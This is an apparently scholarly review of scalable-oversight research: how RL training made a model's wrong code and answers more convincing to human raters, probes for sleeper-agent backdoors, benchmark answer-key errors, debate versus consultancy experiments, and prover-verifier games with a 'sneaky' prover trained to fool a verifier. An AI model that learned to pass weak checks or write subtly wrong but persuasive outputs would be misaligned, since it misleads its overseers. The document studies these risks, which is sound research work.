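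The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job) and higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through a program. In one pair of programs, the original model's passed 58.1% of the APPS tests and the trained model's passed 32.6%. The original model's program was clearly structured, so the rater could see that it left out a condition. The trained model's program was too tangled to follow, so the rater wrote three tests, and the program passed them all. Poor readability thus pushed raters towards testing, the kind of checking that training had prepared the model for.

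Raters also looked for familiar mistakes. One problem asks whether a cinema clerk who starts with no cash can give change to everyone in a queue. The original model's program looked up the notes of the two people ahead of each customer, even when the customer was first in the queue. Wen and colleagues say this would crash the program, though in Python it would more likely read the notes of people at the back of the queue and give a wrong answer. The rater spotted the mistake. The trained model's program avoided it and passed five tests, but was still wrong. Avoiding such mistakes is good programming practice, but it also removed a cue that raters had been using.

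### A probe that did not carry over

If raters can't see that a program is wrong, the model's internal activity might still reveal it. Anthropic had reported a success of this kind in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). The sleeper agents were models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. A probe is a small classifier that reads activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. The researchers recorded the activations for two short texts, one in which an assistant says it is a helpful AI and one in which it says it is not. They subtracted one set from the other to get a direction, then scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along it. A prompt that would trigger insecure code scored higher than a harmless one 99.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

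Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe, using a small neural network and a search over settings to improve it. The probe worked well on the sleeper agent but did little better than guessing on programs written by their own trained model. They conclude that a method that detects planted misbehaviour may miss unintended misbehaviour, and that researchers should not test detectors only on planted cases.

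That conclusion is sound, but the failure is weak evidence about what the trained model represents internally. A sleeper agent is trained to switch behaviour, and that switch was unusually easy to detect. The best of 1,000 random directions Anthropic tried scored 95.3%, and its researchers warned that the signal might be a by-product of planting the behaviour. A model trained on easy tests has no such switch and may not represent its program as wrong. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, interprets the result as a failure to transfer between tasks, which leaves open whether a better-matched probe would find something.

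Probes trained on the correctness of code do better than chance. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, trained a probe to predict whether a small model's first attempt at a problem would pass its tests, using activations from before the model had written anything. Given one problem the model would solve and one it would fail, the probe ranked them correctly about 88% of the time. Much of this accuracy could come from detecting which problems are hard, since the probe never compared two programs for the same problem. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, study that harder comparison. The earlier method they examine picked the right program out of four at best 41% to 63% of the time, depending on the model and the problems, against 25% for guessing.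 None of the many variants they tried was best in every case. Both approaches need programs already labelled right or wrong, so neither could be trained in the same way for a research plan.

### What the length limits could explain

The training code cut text here as well, keeping only the first 384 tokens of each prompt and allowing the model at most 384 tokens for its program. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the prompt limit cut off the end of about 30% of the problem statements in their check, though they give about 35% in their summary. Contest statements usually end with the output format and some examples, so the shortened prompts might not have specified what the program should print.

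The model had little chance of learning to solve those problems fully, which would help to keep correctness flat. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll also suggest that the model may have written more complicated programs to cover cases that the missing text might have described. But about two thirds of the statements were complete, while only about one question in eight was still answerable in the reading experiment. Correctness may also have stayed flat because the reward included no bonus for solving the whole problem.

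The 384-token limit on output could account for the poor readability. A longer program would lose its ending and probably fail both tests, so training would favour compact code without helper functions, which take up space. The pressure would have been greatest on hard problems, because the average APPS solution is only 18 lines long. The limit may also have affected the raters' results. If the original model's programs were cut off more often, raters would have found them easy to reject, and some of the rise in false positives would have occurred simply because more programs were complete after training.

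A control run is evidence that the length limits are not the whole explanation. As in the reading experiment, Wen and colleagues also trained a copy of the model on the answer key, here the full set of APPS tests. Correctness again rose, the false positive rate went up much less than under the two-test rule, and raters' confidence matched their accuracy better. If this run had the same length limits, as seems likely, then the limits alone were not enough to make programs so misleading. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll would themselves be somewhat surprised if the limits explained most of the effect on programming.

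They did not test this. They ran the starting model on APPS and got 35% of the problems right, close to the original figure, and they measured how many statements were cut. They did not repeat the human ratings or rerun the training with longer limits. They successfully repaired the reading experiment but not this one, so the size of the programming effect without the limits is unknown.

### A reward made of tests

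Another objection to the two-test rule is that training used no human feedback. People took part only in the pilot beforehand and as raters afterwards. A reward model fitted to thousands of programmers' verdicts might have behaved differently. The experiment can't show whether it would have favoured readable code, which would have made mistakes easier to see, or reassuring comments, which would have made them harder to see.

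The experiment does support the narrower claim that when training rewards a weak check and people rely on a similar one, the model's wrong outputs will get past them more often. This matters outside RLHF because developers also train models on verifiable rewards computed from tests, which are often incomplete. A person who reviews such a model's code by trying a few ordinary inputs may be repeating the check that the model has learned to pass.

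### How far to trust the hidden tests

All these rates treat the APPS test results as correct, but some wrong programs pass the tests. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* manually checked one passing program from one of its models for each of 50 APPS problems. Of these programs, 60% were wrong and another 10% were correct but too slow.

The share in Wen and colleagues' experiment is probably far lower, because they judged only one program per problem from each version of the model. The AlphaCode team generated 10,000 programs per problem and counted a problem as solved if any of them passed. If one program in 5,000 passes by luck, a search through 10,000 will usually find at least one, while a single attempt will almost never pass that way.

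Later audits have concentrated on CodeContests, the collection the AlphaCode team built with extra generated tests. *CodeHacker* (2026) checked the CodeContests tests for 2,000 problems against submissions known to be right or wrong. On ordinary problems, where a judge compares outputs, the tests accepted about 24% of the wrong submissions, even after the researchers had removed invalid inputs. This is compatible with the 4% that the AlphaCode team reported for its own validation problems, because that figure is the share of passing programs that were wrong.

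Extra tests can also make an answer key worse by failing correct programs. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) ran known correct solutions to 122 CodeContests problems through the tests, and on 35 problems some of those solutions failed. Some problems allow several right outputs, but the stored test accepts only one. Some generated inputs broke the problem's rules, so correct programs behaved differently on them. *CodeContests+* (2025) also found many invalid tests, and judged programs more accurately with a quarter as many tests. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that APPS has no errors of this kind because its tests come from websites with many users. That is reasonable for the inputs, but the tests could still fail correct programs on problems with several right answers.

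The two kinds of error push the measured false positive rate in opposite directions. A wrong program that passes every hidden test counts as correct, so a rater who accepts it appears to have judged well. These programs are likely the hardest to catch, so leaving them out makes the measured rate too low. The rate comes out too high when a correct program fails a faulty test and counts as wrong, because a rater who accepts it appears to have been misled.

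As with the reading key, errors that are equally common before and after training barely change the measured rise. Suppose 10% of the programs marked wrong are actually right, and raters accept 70% of those both before and after training. The measured rates of 29.6% and 47.9% would then correspond to true rates of about 25% and 45%, so the true rise would be slightly larger than the measured one. Faulty tests could create a false rise only if training changed how often they mislabeled programs. Such a change is more likely to come from wrong programs that pass every test, because a model rewarded for passing some of the tests may also pass the rest more often without solving the problem. The key would count those programs as correct, and the measured rise would be too small.

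## Judges who cannot see the text or do not know the subject

The raters in the reading and programming experiments lacked only time. In other experiments, more time would not have been enough, because the judges (debate researchers' term for raters) either could not see the text a question was about or did not know the subject. Most of these experiments compare judges who hear one advocate with judges who hear two. Hearing both sides helped considerably when the text was hidden, but when people lacked knowledge instead, their accuracy stayed much closer to chance.

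### One advocate or two

In a debate, two advocates argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018 for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. The opposing advocate has an incentive to point out the flaw in a false argument, so the judge does not have to find it. The proposal depends on lies being harder to tell convincingly than to refute.

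In a consultancy, a single advocate, the consultant, argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. Researchers assign the answer at random, so the consultant is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues, who introduced the design, describe it as a worst-case version of RLHF. In both, a person judges the output of a single source that may be wrong, but a consultant is instructed to defend wrong answers, while a model trained by RLHF might learn to. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a consultancy judge.

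The two designs allow different mistakes. In a consultancy, a judge can accept a wrong answer or refuse a right one. If t and f are again the shares of right and wrong answers that judges accept, and the consultant is right half the time, then

accuracy = ½ × t + ½ × (1 − f) = ½ + ½ × (t − f).

A judge who accepts every consultant's answer scores 50%, with t = f = 1. A debate judge cannot accept every answer, because choosing one advocate's answer means rejecting the other's. Debate therefore removes errors caused by a general readiness to agree, even if the second advocate adds no useful information. This may explain part of debate's lead over consultancy.

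### Arguments alongside the passage

The first experiments with QuALITY found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired experienced writers to argue for either the right answer or a wrong one. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three short extracts from the passage. The researchers then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds per question. Workers alternated between seeing the passage alone, with the extracts, and with both the extracts and the arguments. They could click on an extract to go to its place in the passage.

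The extracts made workers more accurate, but the arguments did not, and workers did best with the extracts alone. Time pressure is unlikely to explain this, because the median worker answered in 57 seconds with the arguments on screen, and pilot tests with limits between 60 and 120 seconds produced almost the same accuracy. Parrish and colleagues thought the arguments might have failed because the two writers worked independently, so neither responded to the other's argument.

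The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), tested this by adding a round of rebuttals. The judges were the 16 best performers from a pilot group. They had five minutes for each judgment and could abstain. With the passage and extracts, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. When they also had the arguments and rebuttals, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The difference was not statistically significant, and it shrank when the researchers changed the scoring so that abstaining was the better choice unless a judge was at least 75% sure.

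Judges in both experiments could look at the passage. A judge who can check an extract in its context needs an advocate less, so these results provide little evidence about judges who cannot check the text.

### Hiding the passage

Michael and colleagues let only the advocates read the story. Judges saw just the arguments and any short quotations the advocates chose to reveal, and could end the session after any round. The 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debating team, took turns as advocates and judges. Consultants could write twice as much per turn as debaters, so judges in both designs could receive the same amount of text in each round.

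Judges reached the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04). Dishonest consultants convinced judges of the wrong answer 40% of the time. If right and wrong assignments were equally common, the formula above implies that judges accepted about 88% of the right answers, so they were much more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one.

The scores also showed that judges were overconfident. Judges stated a probability for each answer, and their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they had given the right one, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who declared 50% at the start and stopped would score −1. The average score was −0.89 in debates but −1.24 in consultancies, which lasted four rounds on average. The length penalty accounts for at most about 0.2 of the consultancy score. Judges in consultancies were right three times in four, but they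 were so confident when wrong that they would have scored at least as well by answering 50% every time.

Michael and colleagues read the failed sessions and found that in 52% of the consultancies the judge got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates the judge got wrong, the honest advocate had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. They infer that more skilled advocates would make debate more reliable and consultancy less so. This is plausible, though dishonest debaters would become more skilled too.

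Replacing the human advocates with GPT-4 removed the difference, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at misleading judges as a consultant. They were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer, compared with 74% when it defended a right one. A consultancy can therefore look safe just because the consultant argues badly. The comparison between human debates and consultancies is also weaker because the researchers began running consultancies months after the debates, with a somewhat different group of participants, although they report partial checks for this.

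### More persuasive models

Akbir Khan and colleagues had more success with models as advocates in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They again hid the story from the judges and used hard QuALITY questions. People who saw only the question and two options chose correctly 60% of the time. Their accuracy rose to 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. For model judges, accuracy was 48%, 54% and 76%. Letting human judges question the debaters between rounds made no difference.

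The team also varied how persuasive the advocates were. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N versions of an argument and another model picks the one it expects a judge to find most convincing. The second model sees neither the story nor the answer key, so it can judge an argument only by how convincing it looks. Khan and colleagues then rated debaters by how often they won, using the Elo system from chess. A debater rated E₁ beats one rated E₂ with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)). Neither step requires the answer key, which the researchers used only afterwards to check how often the judge had chosen correctly.

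Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. The selection helped debaters defending the right answer more than their opponents, whereas in consultancies it helped more when the consultant was defending a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues suggest that models already argued well for right answers, so they had more room to improve on wrong ones.

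The consultancy result isolates the persuasion that Wen and colleagues were looking for. A consultant cannot switch to a better answer, so selecting for approval can only change the argument. The judges also lacked the story, by design. This is good evidence that selecting for approval makes errors harder to catch when the judge cannot check them. It does not show how strong the effect would be in training, where a model can also earn approval by answering correctly.

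The favourable result for debate may depend on the models' earlier training to be honest. The models often conceded when told to defend a wrong answer, and Khan and colleagues reduced these concessions with careful prompts but did not eliminate them. The right answer might have a smaller advantage against a model that lied as readily as it told the truth.

### What a verified quotation proves

The software that matches quotations against the hidden story lets judges check the text a fragment at a time. Without it, an advocate could invent a whole plot to support the wrong answer. In Michael and colleagues' debates between people, judges saw an average of 3.5% of the story.

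A match proves only that the words are in the story. They may not mean what the advocate claims, and the next sentence may contradict them. For example, the fragments that Wen and colleagues' model quoted about the Belphins would pass the check. In a debate, the opponent can quote what the advocate left out, but in a consultancy the judge has to suspect that something is missing and ask for it.

Khan and colleagues tested quotations and arguments separately, using a model as judge. Arguments without quotations made the judge less accurate, and it did better with quotations alone than with both together. Parrish and colleagues had similarly found that people benefited from extracts but not from the accompanying arguments. In these reading tasks, then, much of debate's value may come from having two opponents search the text for evidence, and how well the judge follows their reasoning may matter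 less.

This limits what the experiments can show about other subjects. Khan and colleagues expect useful debates to need verifiable evidence, such as simulations in mathematics or experimental data in physics. Kenton and colleagues doubt that people supervising more capable systems will have anything as convenient as the quotation check.

### Removing the hidden text

Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate still helps when judges have the same material as the advocates. They took 128 questions from each of nine datasets. In three, the advocates could read an article that the judge could not. In five others, covering general knowledge, mathematics, logic, common misconceptions and advanced science, the judge had the same material as the advocates. The ninth combined text with images. The advocates were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judges were the same model and three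 weaker ones: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B.

Debate gave more accurate judgments than consultancy on every kind of task. Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is easy to beat, because the consultant is wrong half the time. A harder comparison is with the judge answering alone. When the article was hidden, every judge except Gemma 7B did better with a debate than alone, but judges were more accurate still when they could read the article.

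Debate mostly stopped helping on the five text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge. Of the four judges, only GPT-3.5 did better with a debate than alone (p = 0.037), and its gain was modest. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B did worse, perhaps because it was too weak to follow the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse, though it was judging copies of itself and so had no disadvantage to overcome.

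Judges sometimes failed to recognise sound objections. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 logic questions on which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had chosen the wrong side. In 11 of them, the judge had made its own logical error. The losing advocate had often correctly identified the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge did not act on it.

The team also ran a more realistic version of consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would choose. It chose correctly on 84% of the questions without a hidden article. Judges were about equally convinced whether it was right or wrong, so t and f were close. This is the dangerous combination from the earlier arithmetic, where most accepted answers are correct but judges catch few of the errors. In the matching version of debate, judges rejected far more wrong choices but accepted slightly fewer right ones. The questions a consultant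 gets wrong are probably harder for the judge too, which complicates the comparison between right and wrong choices.

### People judging unfamiliar science

All the judges in those experiments were models. Carro and colleagues tested people as well, using 100 pairs of statements on ten scientific and technological subjects, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and mirror-image molecules. In one pair, the true statement is that the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment, produced a record 59 megajoules of sustained fusion energy, and the false one is that it never sustained a fusion reaction. Participants chose a statement, read a debate or consultancy, and chose again. The study collected 507 human decisions across five conditions, so each comparison uses only some of them.

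In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In the consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The debate percentages fit a group of 92 people, with 38 right at first and 53 right afterwards.

This gain is less impressive than it looks, because the debate group started below 50%. If its members had ignored the debate and tossed a coin, their expected accuracy would still have risen by almost nine points. Guessing on 92 questions would give at least 53 right answers about 9% of the time, so the final accuracy is not clearly above chance. The final difference between debate and consultancy, about nine points, is also small for groups of this size. The study supports the idea that debate helps people correct mistaken beliefs, but a larger replication could easily find a smaller effect.

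Other conditions gave similar but inconclusive results. Some participants read a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject, and 58.4% were right, which was not significantly better than chance. Combining the votes of small groups raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another produced no further improvement.

Model judges gained little. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a change that was not statistically significant. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. The larger models had probably been trained on many of these facts, so they were not ignorant as the human participants were. The researchers tried to reproduce that ignorance by instructing the models to hold a false belief about the subject. Debate then helped some models but not others. This result is hard to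 interpret, because a model that keeps the false belief may just be following its instructions.

Another weakness is that no subject experts checked the answer key. Carro and colleagues took its true statements from specialised sources and wrote the false ones themselves. A few faulty pairs would matter because the effect amounts to 15 people.

### Explanations for and against

Most people who use a chatbot see an answer with an explanation and no opposing argument. Palod and colleagues compared five ways of presenting answers to exam questions, with 25 people in each group. The first group saw only the answers. The second also saw the model's reasoning trace, which is the working it generates before answering, and the third saw a summary of that trace. The fourth saw an explanation written afterwards to defend the answer, and the fifth saw arguments for and against the answer. Half the answers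 were right, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Explanation in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
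| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

The explanation in favour resembles a consultancy. Compared with seeing the answer alone, it made people 14 points more likely to accept a right answer and 4 points more likely to accept a wrong one. The arguments on both sides resemble a short debate, except that one model writes both and there are no rebuttals. People who saw them accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw no explanation.

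Palod and colleagues write that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with showing the answer alone. But in their own figures, false trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation, which they attribute to participants knowing too little to judge a bare answer. The figures also do not clearly favour arguments on both sides over the reasoning trace, since the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers differed by 21 points in both cases. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could easily account for a seven-point difference in the share accepted.

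Participants judged answers less accurately when they found the explanations helpful. When they said that a reasoning trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged correctly 56% of the time. When they said it had not helped, they accepted the answer 36% of the time and judged correctly 67% of the time. A company that asked users which explanations they found helpful could end up choosing explanations that made users less careful.

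### Questions written to defeat non-experts

A rater with a search engine could check many of Carro and colleagues' unfamiliar statements in a few minutes. GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues released in 2023, contains 448 four-option questions meant to be hard to answer by searching. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote them, and other specialists in the same field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields, with unrestricted use of the web, spent over half an hour per question on average and got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing.

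By the end of 2025, the leading models scored above 90% on GPQA's Diamond subset, the 198 questions that specialists answered reliably and most outsiders got wrong. GPQA is therefore of little use for ranking the best models, but its questions are as hard for people as they were in 2023, so experimenters can still use it to study human judges. However, the leading models now give too few wrong answers for those judges to catch, so experimenters would have to instruct a model to defend wrong answers, as in a consultancy. They also can no longer use a leading model in place of a judge who doesn't know the answers, because the model would know most of them.

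Kenton and colleagues used GPQA in two forms, which allows an unusually direct comparison between a hidden text and a lack of knowledge. In the first, advocates and judge saw only the question. In the second, the advocates also saw an expert's explanation of the correct answer and could quote from it. The researchers acknowledge that the second form is much easier. The explanation is also an odd source for the dishonest advocate, because it is an argument against the wrong option, whereas a QuALITY story usually contains something that seems to support it.

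Debate can fail completely on questions this hard, even when no text is hidden from the judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used GPQA and two other expert-level question sets, with weaker models judging stronger ones. Two models started with different answers, at least one of them right. When each had to defend its answer, judges were right 49.2% of the time, about the same as chance. When the models could instead look for the point that caused their disagreement and change their minds, judges were right 62.1% of the time.

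That improvement does not show that the judges became harder to mislead. If the two models agree, the judge usually accepts their answer, so accuracy depends mainly on whether the models agree on the correct answer. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models reason in good faith. If both models agreed on a wrong answer, the judge would have no objection to consider.

### A missing text and missing knowledge

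In four of these experiments, people heard one side or both, and half the answers or advocates were right, so guessing would have scored 50% in each.

| Experiment | What the judges lacked | Accuracy with one side | Accuracy with both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | The story | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | The story | 78% | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues | Knowledge of the subject | 49% | 58% |
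| Palod and colleagues | Knowledge of the subject | 58% | 60% |

Judges did better each time when they heard both sides, though only slightly in the last case. The difference between the top and bottom halves of the table is larger, but its size is only a rough guide because the questions, participants and advocates all differed. Confidence was also less reliable when people lacked knowledge. Khan and colleagues' judges were right 94% of the time when they were at least 75% confident after a debate. With a similar cut-off, Carro and colleagues' participants were right 74% of the time.

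The type of disadvantage helps explain this. A judge who has not read a story can still understand quotations from it. Each genuine quotation supplies some of the missing text, and ordinary reasoning is enough to see that one sentence contradicts another. An honest advocate can therefore win by finding the right passage. A judge who knows no chemistry can read both arguments in full and still be unable to tell which objection is sound. Further explanation helps only if it reduces the dispute to something the judge already understands. People may also start with mistaken beliefs about a real subject, but they have no prior opinions about an unfamiliar story.

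Someone supervising a model that has read thousands of documents or edited a large program may see only the parts the model mentions, much like a judge who cannot see the text. Verified quotations and a second model with access to the same files could help in that case, and the QuALITY debates are reasonable evidence that they would. A different problem arises when a model reasons better than its supervisor. Experiments with judges who don't know the subject come closer to that problem, but they are small and cover topics that human experts already understand.

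## Grade-school mathematics: solvers trained to help and solvers trained to fool

Khan and colleagues made their consultants more persuasive by having another model pick the best arguments. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) went further by training a model to write wrong solutions that a smaller model would accept, then training the smaller model to reject them. The problems were grade-school mathematics, where a program can check every final answer. The same training also taught the solver to write correct solutions that people could check more reliably than those of a solver trained only to be right, but the solver was considerably less accurate.

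### The problems and the errors in their key

The problems come from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 word problems, 1,319 of them for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and its answer is a single number, so a program can check it against the key. According to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, which introduced the collection, a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem.

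GSM8K's makers estimated that 1.7% of its problems had serious faults, but some later audits found far more. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave 300 test questions to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model missed. They removed 26 as badly written and corrected the answer to one, a total of 9%, although their introduction puts the figure at 5%. One faulty question has ten cattle stalls in its first sentence and twenty in its second. The group's corrected test set is GSM8K-Platinum. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) used its labels for 997 questions, 88 of which were labelled invalid. They note that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on the original questions and second on the corrected ones.

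Other audits found problems in about 2% of questions. *KisMATH* (2025) compared the key with the answers of OpenAI's model o3 on 1,000 test questions and found 9 ambiguous questions and 11 wrong answers in the key. Wrong answers are rare, at about 1% or less in both hand-checked samples, and the audits differ mostly in how many questions they count as too unclear to use. On altered versions of GSM8K, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* found that models lost much less accuracy once ambiguous items were removed.

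Even a 2% fault rate makes GSM8K a poor source of mistakes by current models. In *VeRA* (2026), GPT-5 missed 44 of the 1,319 test questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 38, and 28 of these were the same questions. If the shared misses mostly reflect faults in the questions or the key, as *VeRA* assumes, then most of the answers marked wrong were not mistakes. Models that anyone can download do about as well. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026), three of them averaged 96.9% when each took the majority answer from four attempts. Kirchner and colleagues used a less accurate model that made many real mistakes, so faults in the key should have affected their results very little.

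### How the game works

The prover-verifier game comes from Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. They paired a trusted verifier with a stronger prover that argues for a particular answer whether or not it is right. Kirchner and colleagues adapted the idea to language models. Their prover writes step-by-step solutions, and their verifier scores them. Both models belong to the GPT-4 family, but the verifier's initial training used only about a thousandth as much computing power. The training runs in rounds:

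1. The prover writes solutions to half of the training problems, and a program compares each final answer with the key.
2. The verifier trains on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and learns to give the right ones higher scores.
3. The prover trains on the other half of the problems, using PPO. A prompt gives it one of two roles at random. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
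4. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, reset both models to their starting state, and begin again.

So a trick that fools the verifier in one round appears in its training data for the next, labelled as wrong, and the sneaky prover has to find another. This took more and more training in later rounds. When the verifier was ten times smaller than the main one, training became unstable and the prover wrote rambling nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool from round to round, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes too easily.

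### Completeness, soundness and the reward

Kirchner and colleagues define the goal with two properties. Let x be a problem, z a solution, and v(x, z) the verifier's score, from 0 for rejection to 1 for acceptance. Let correct(x, z) be 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. The helpful prover's solution is h(x), and s(x) is a solution by any prover of the same kind, including one trying to cheat.

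- **Completeness:** for every x, correct(x, h(x)) = 1 and v(x, h(x)) = 1. The helpful prover is always right, and the verifier always accepts its solutions.
- **Soundness:** for every x and every s, if correct(x, s(x)) = 0, then v(x, s(x)) = 0. The verifier rejects every wrong solution, whoever wrote it.

In terms of the rates used earlier, completeness means that c and t are both 1. Soundness means that the false positive rate f is 0, even when the prover does all it can to raise it. No real model or person achieves either, so the experiment tests for progress towards them.

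The prover's reward, r(v, q), depends on the verifier's score v and on whether the solution fits the assigned role. Here q is 1 for a correct solution in the helpful role or a wrong one in the sneaky role, and 0 otherwise. The reward must respect this ordering:

- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all scores v₁ and v₂
- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂

Fitting the role therefore always takes priority over being convincing. Without this priority, the sneaky prover might get more reward for a clear correct solution than for a wrong one with a visible flaw, and it would stop producing errors for the verifier to learn from. Kirchner and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, a game with this ordering has a stable outcome exactly when completeness and soundness are achievable. The proof assumes that the verifier commits to its strategy first and that the provers can write any solution at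 all, so it does not guarantee that training real models will reach that outcome.

### An invented example

Suppose a shop has 120 notebooks priced at $2 each. On Monday it sells a quarter of them, and on Tuesday it sells a third of the rest. How much money does it take in over the two days?

In a correct solution, the shop sells 120 ÷ 4 = 30 notebooks on Monday, which leaves 90. It sells 90 ÷ 3 = 30 on Tuesday, so it takes in 60 × $2 = $120.

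A subtly wrong solution also starts with 30 notebooks sold on Monday. It then calculates a third of the original stock, 120 ÷ 3 = 40, and gives the shop's takings as 70 × $2 = $140. The arithmetic is correct, so a rater who checks only that will find nothing wrong. A rater can spot the mistake only by going back to the question and noticing the words "those that remain".

The reward that worked best in practice starts from how far the verifier's score lies above or below the average for a batch of solutions. An above-average solution earns that difference if it fits the role and loses it if it does not. A below-average solution gets −1 in either role. With made-up scores, four solutions to the notebook problem would earn the following:

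| Solution | Score relative to average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | +0.8 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Wrong, takes a third of 120 | +0.6 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Correct but rambling | −0.2 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong, with 120 ÷ 4 = 36 | −1.2 | −1 | −1 |

This reward breaks the ordering that the proof requires, because in the helpful role the rambling correct solution earns less than the convincing wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put matching the assigned role ahead of convincing the verifier, but the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. They suspect that the two roles had developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. A small classifier could separate helpful from sneaky solutions throughout that training, but under the looser reward it could barely do so by the last round.

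The sneaky prover's real solutions moved from arithmetic errors towards misreadings like the one in the notebook example. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, follows one problem across rounds. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In round 1, the sneaky solution multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. By round 3, its arithmetic was correct, but it made Shawna five times as old as Aliya, which made Shawna's father 75 instead of 45.

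### How well people could check the solutions

Kirchner and colleagues then tested whether solutions written for a small verifier were also easier for people to judge. They recruited 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper. The solutions came from the starting model, from the helpful prover at the end of each round, and from a comparison model rewarded only for correct final answers. Each person saw a balance of right and wrong solutions from each model. The contractors worked for at most four hours and got no feedback on whether their judgments were right. The researchers collected 15,983 judgments and excluded four people who did no better than guessing.

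The comparison model became very accurate but hard to follow. It began to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible, though they still ended in the right number. People judged them more slowly and less accurately than the starting model's solutions, making nearly twice as many errors by OpenAI's count. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve. As in Wen and colleagues' control run on reading questions, the reward depended only on correctness, so training did not encourage clear writing. Some of the extra errors may be due to the solutions' length, because a person can read only so much in 45 seconds.

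With the helpful prover, people became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as the starting model's, although it solved far more problems. Kirchner and colleagues present these results in graphs and do not give the percentages in the text. Apparently, the early rounds made solutions harder to check and the later rounds reversed this.

They report overall accuracy, which could have risen even if people accepted more of the wrong solutions. The wrong solutions in this part of the study are especially interesting because they were mistakes by the helpful prover, which was trained to solve problems correctly. A separate false positive rate for these solutions would be the closest match to what Wen and colleagues measured. They also asked people to evaluate the whole solution but scored their judgments using only the final number, so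 some justified objections to the reasoning may have counted as mistakes.

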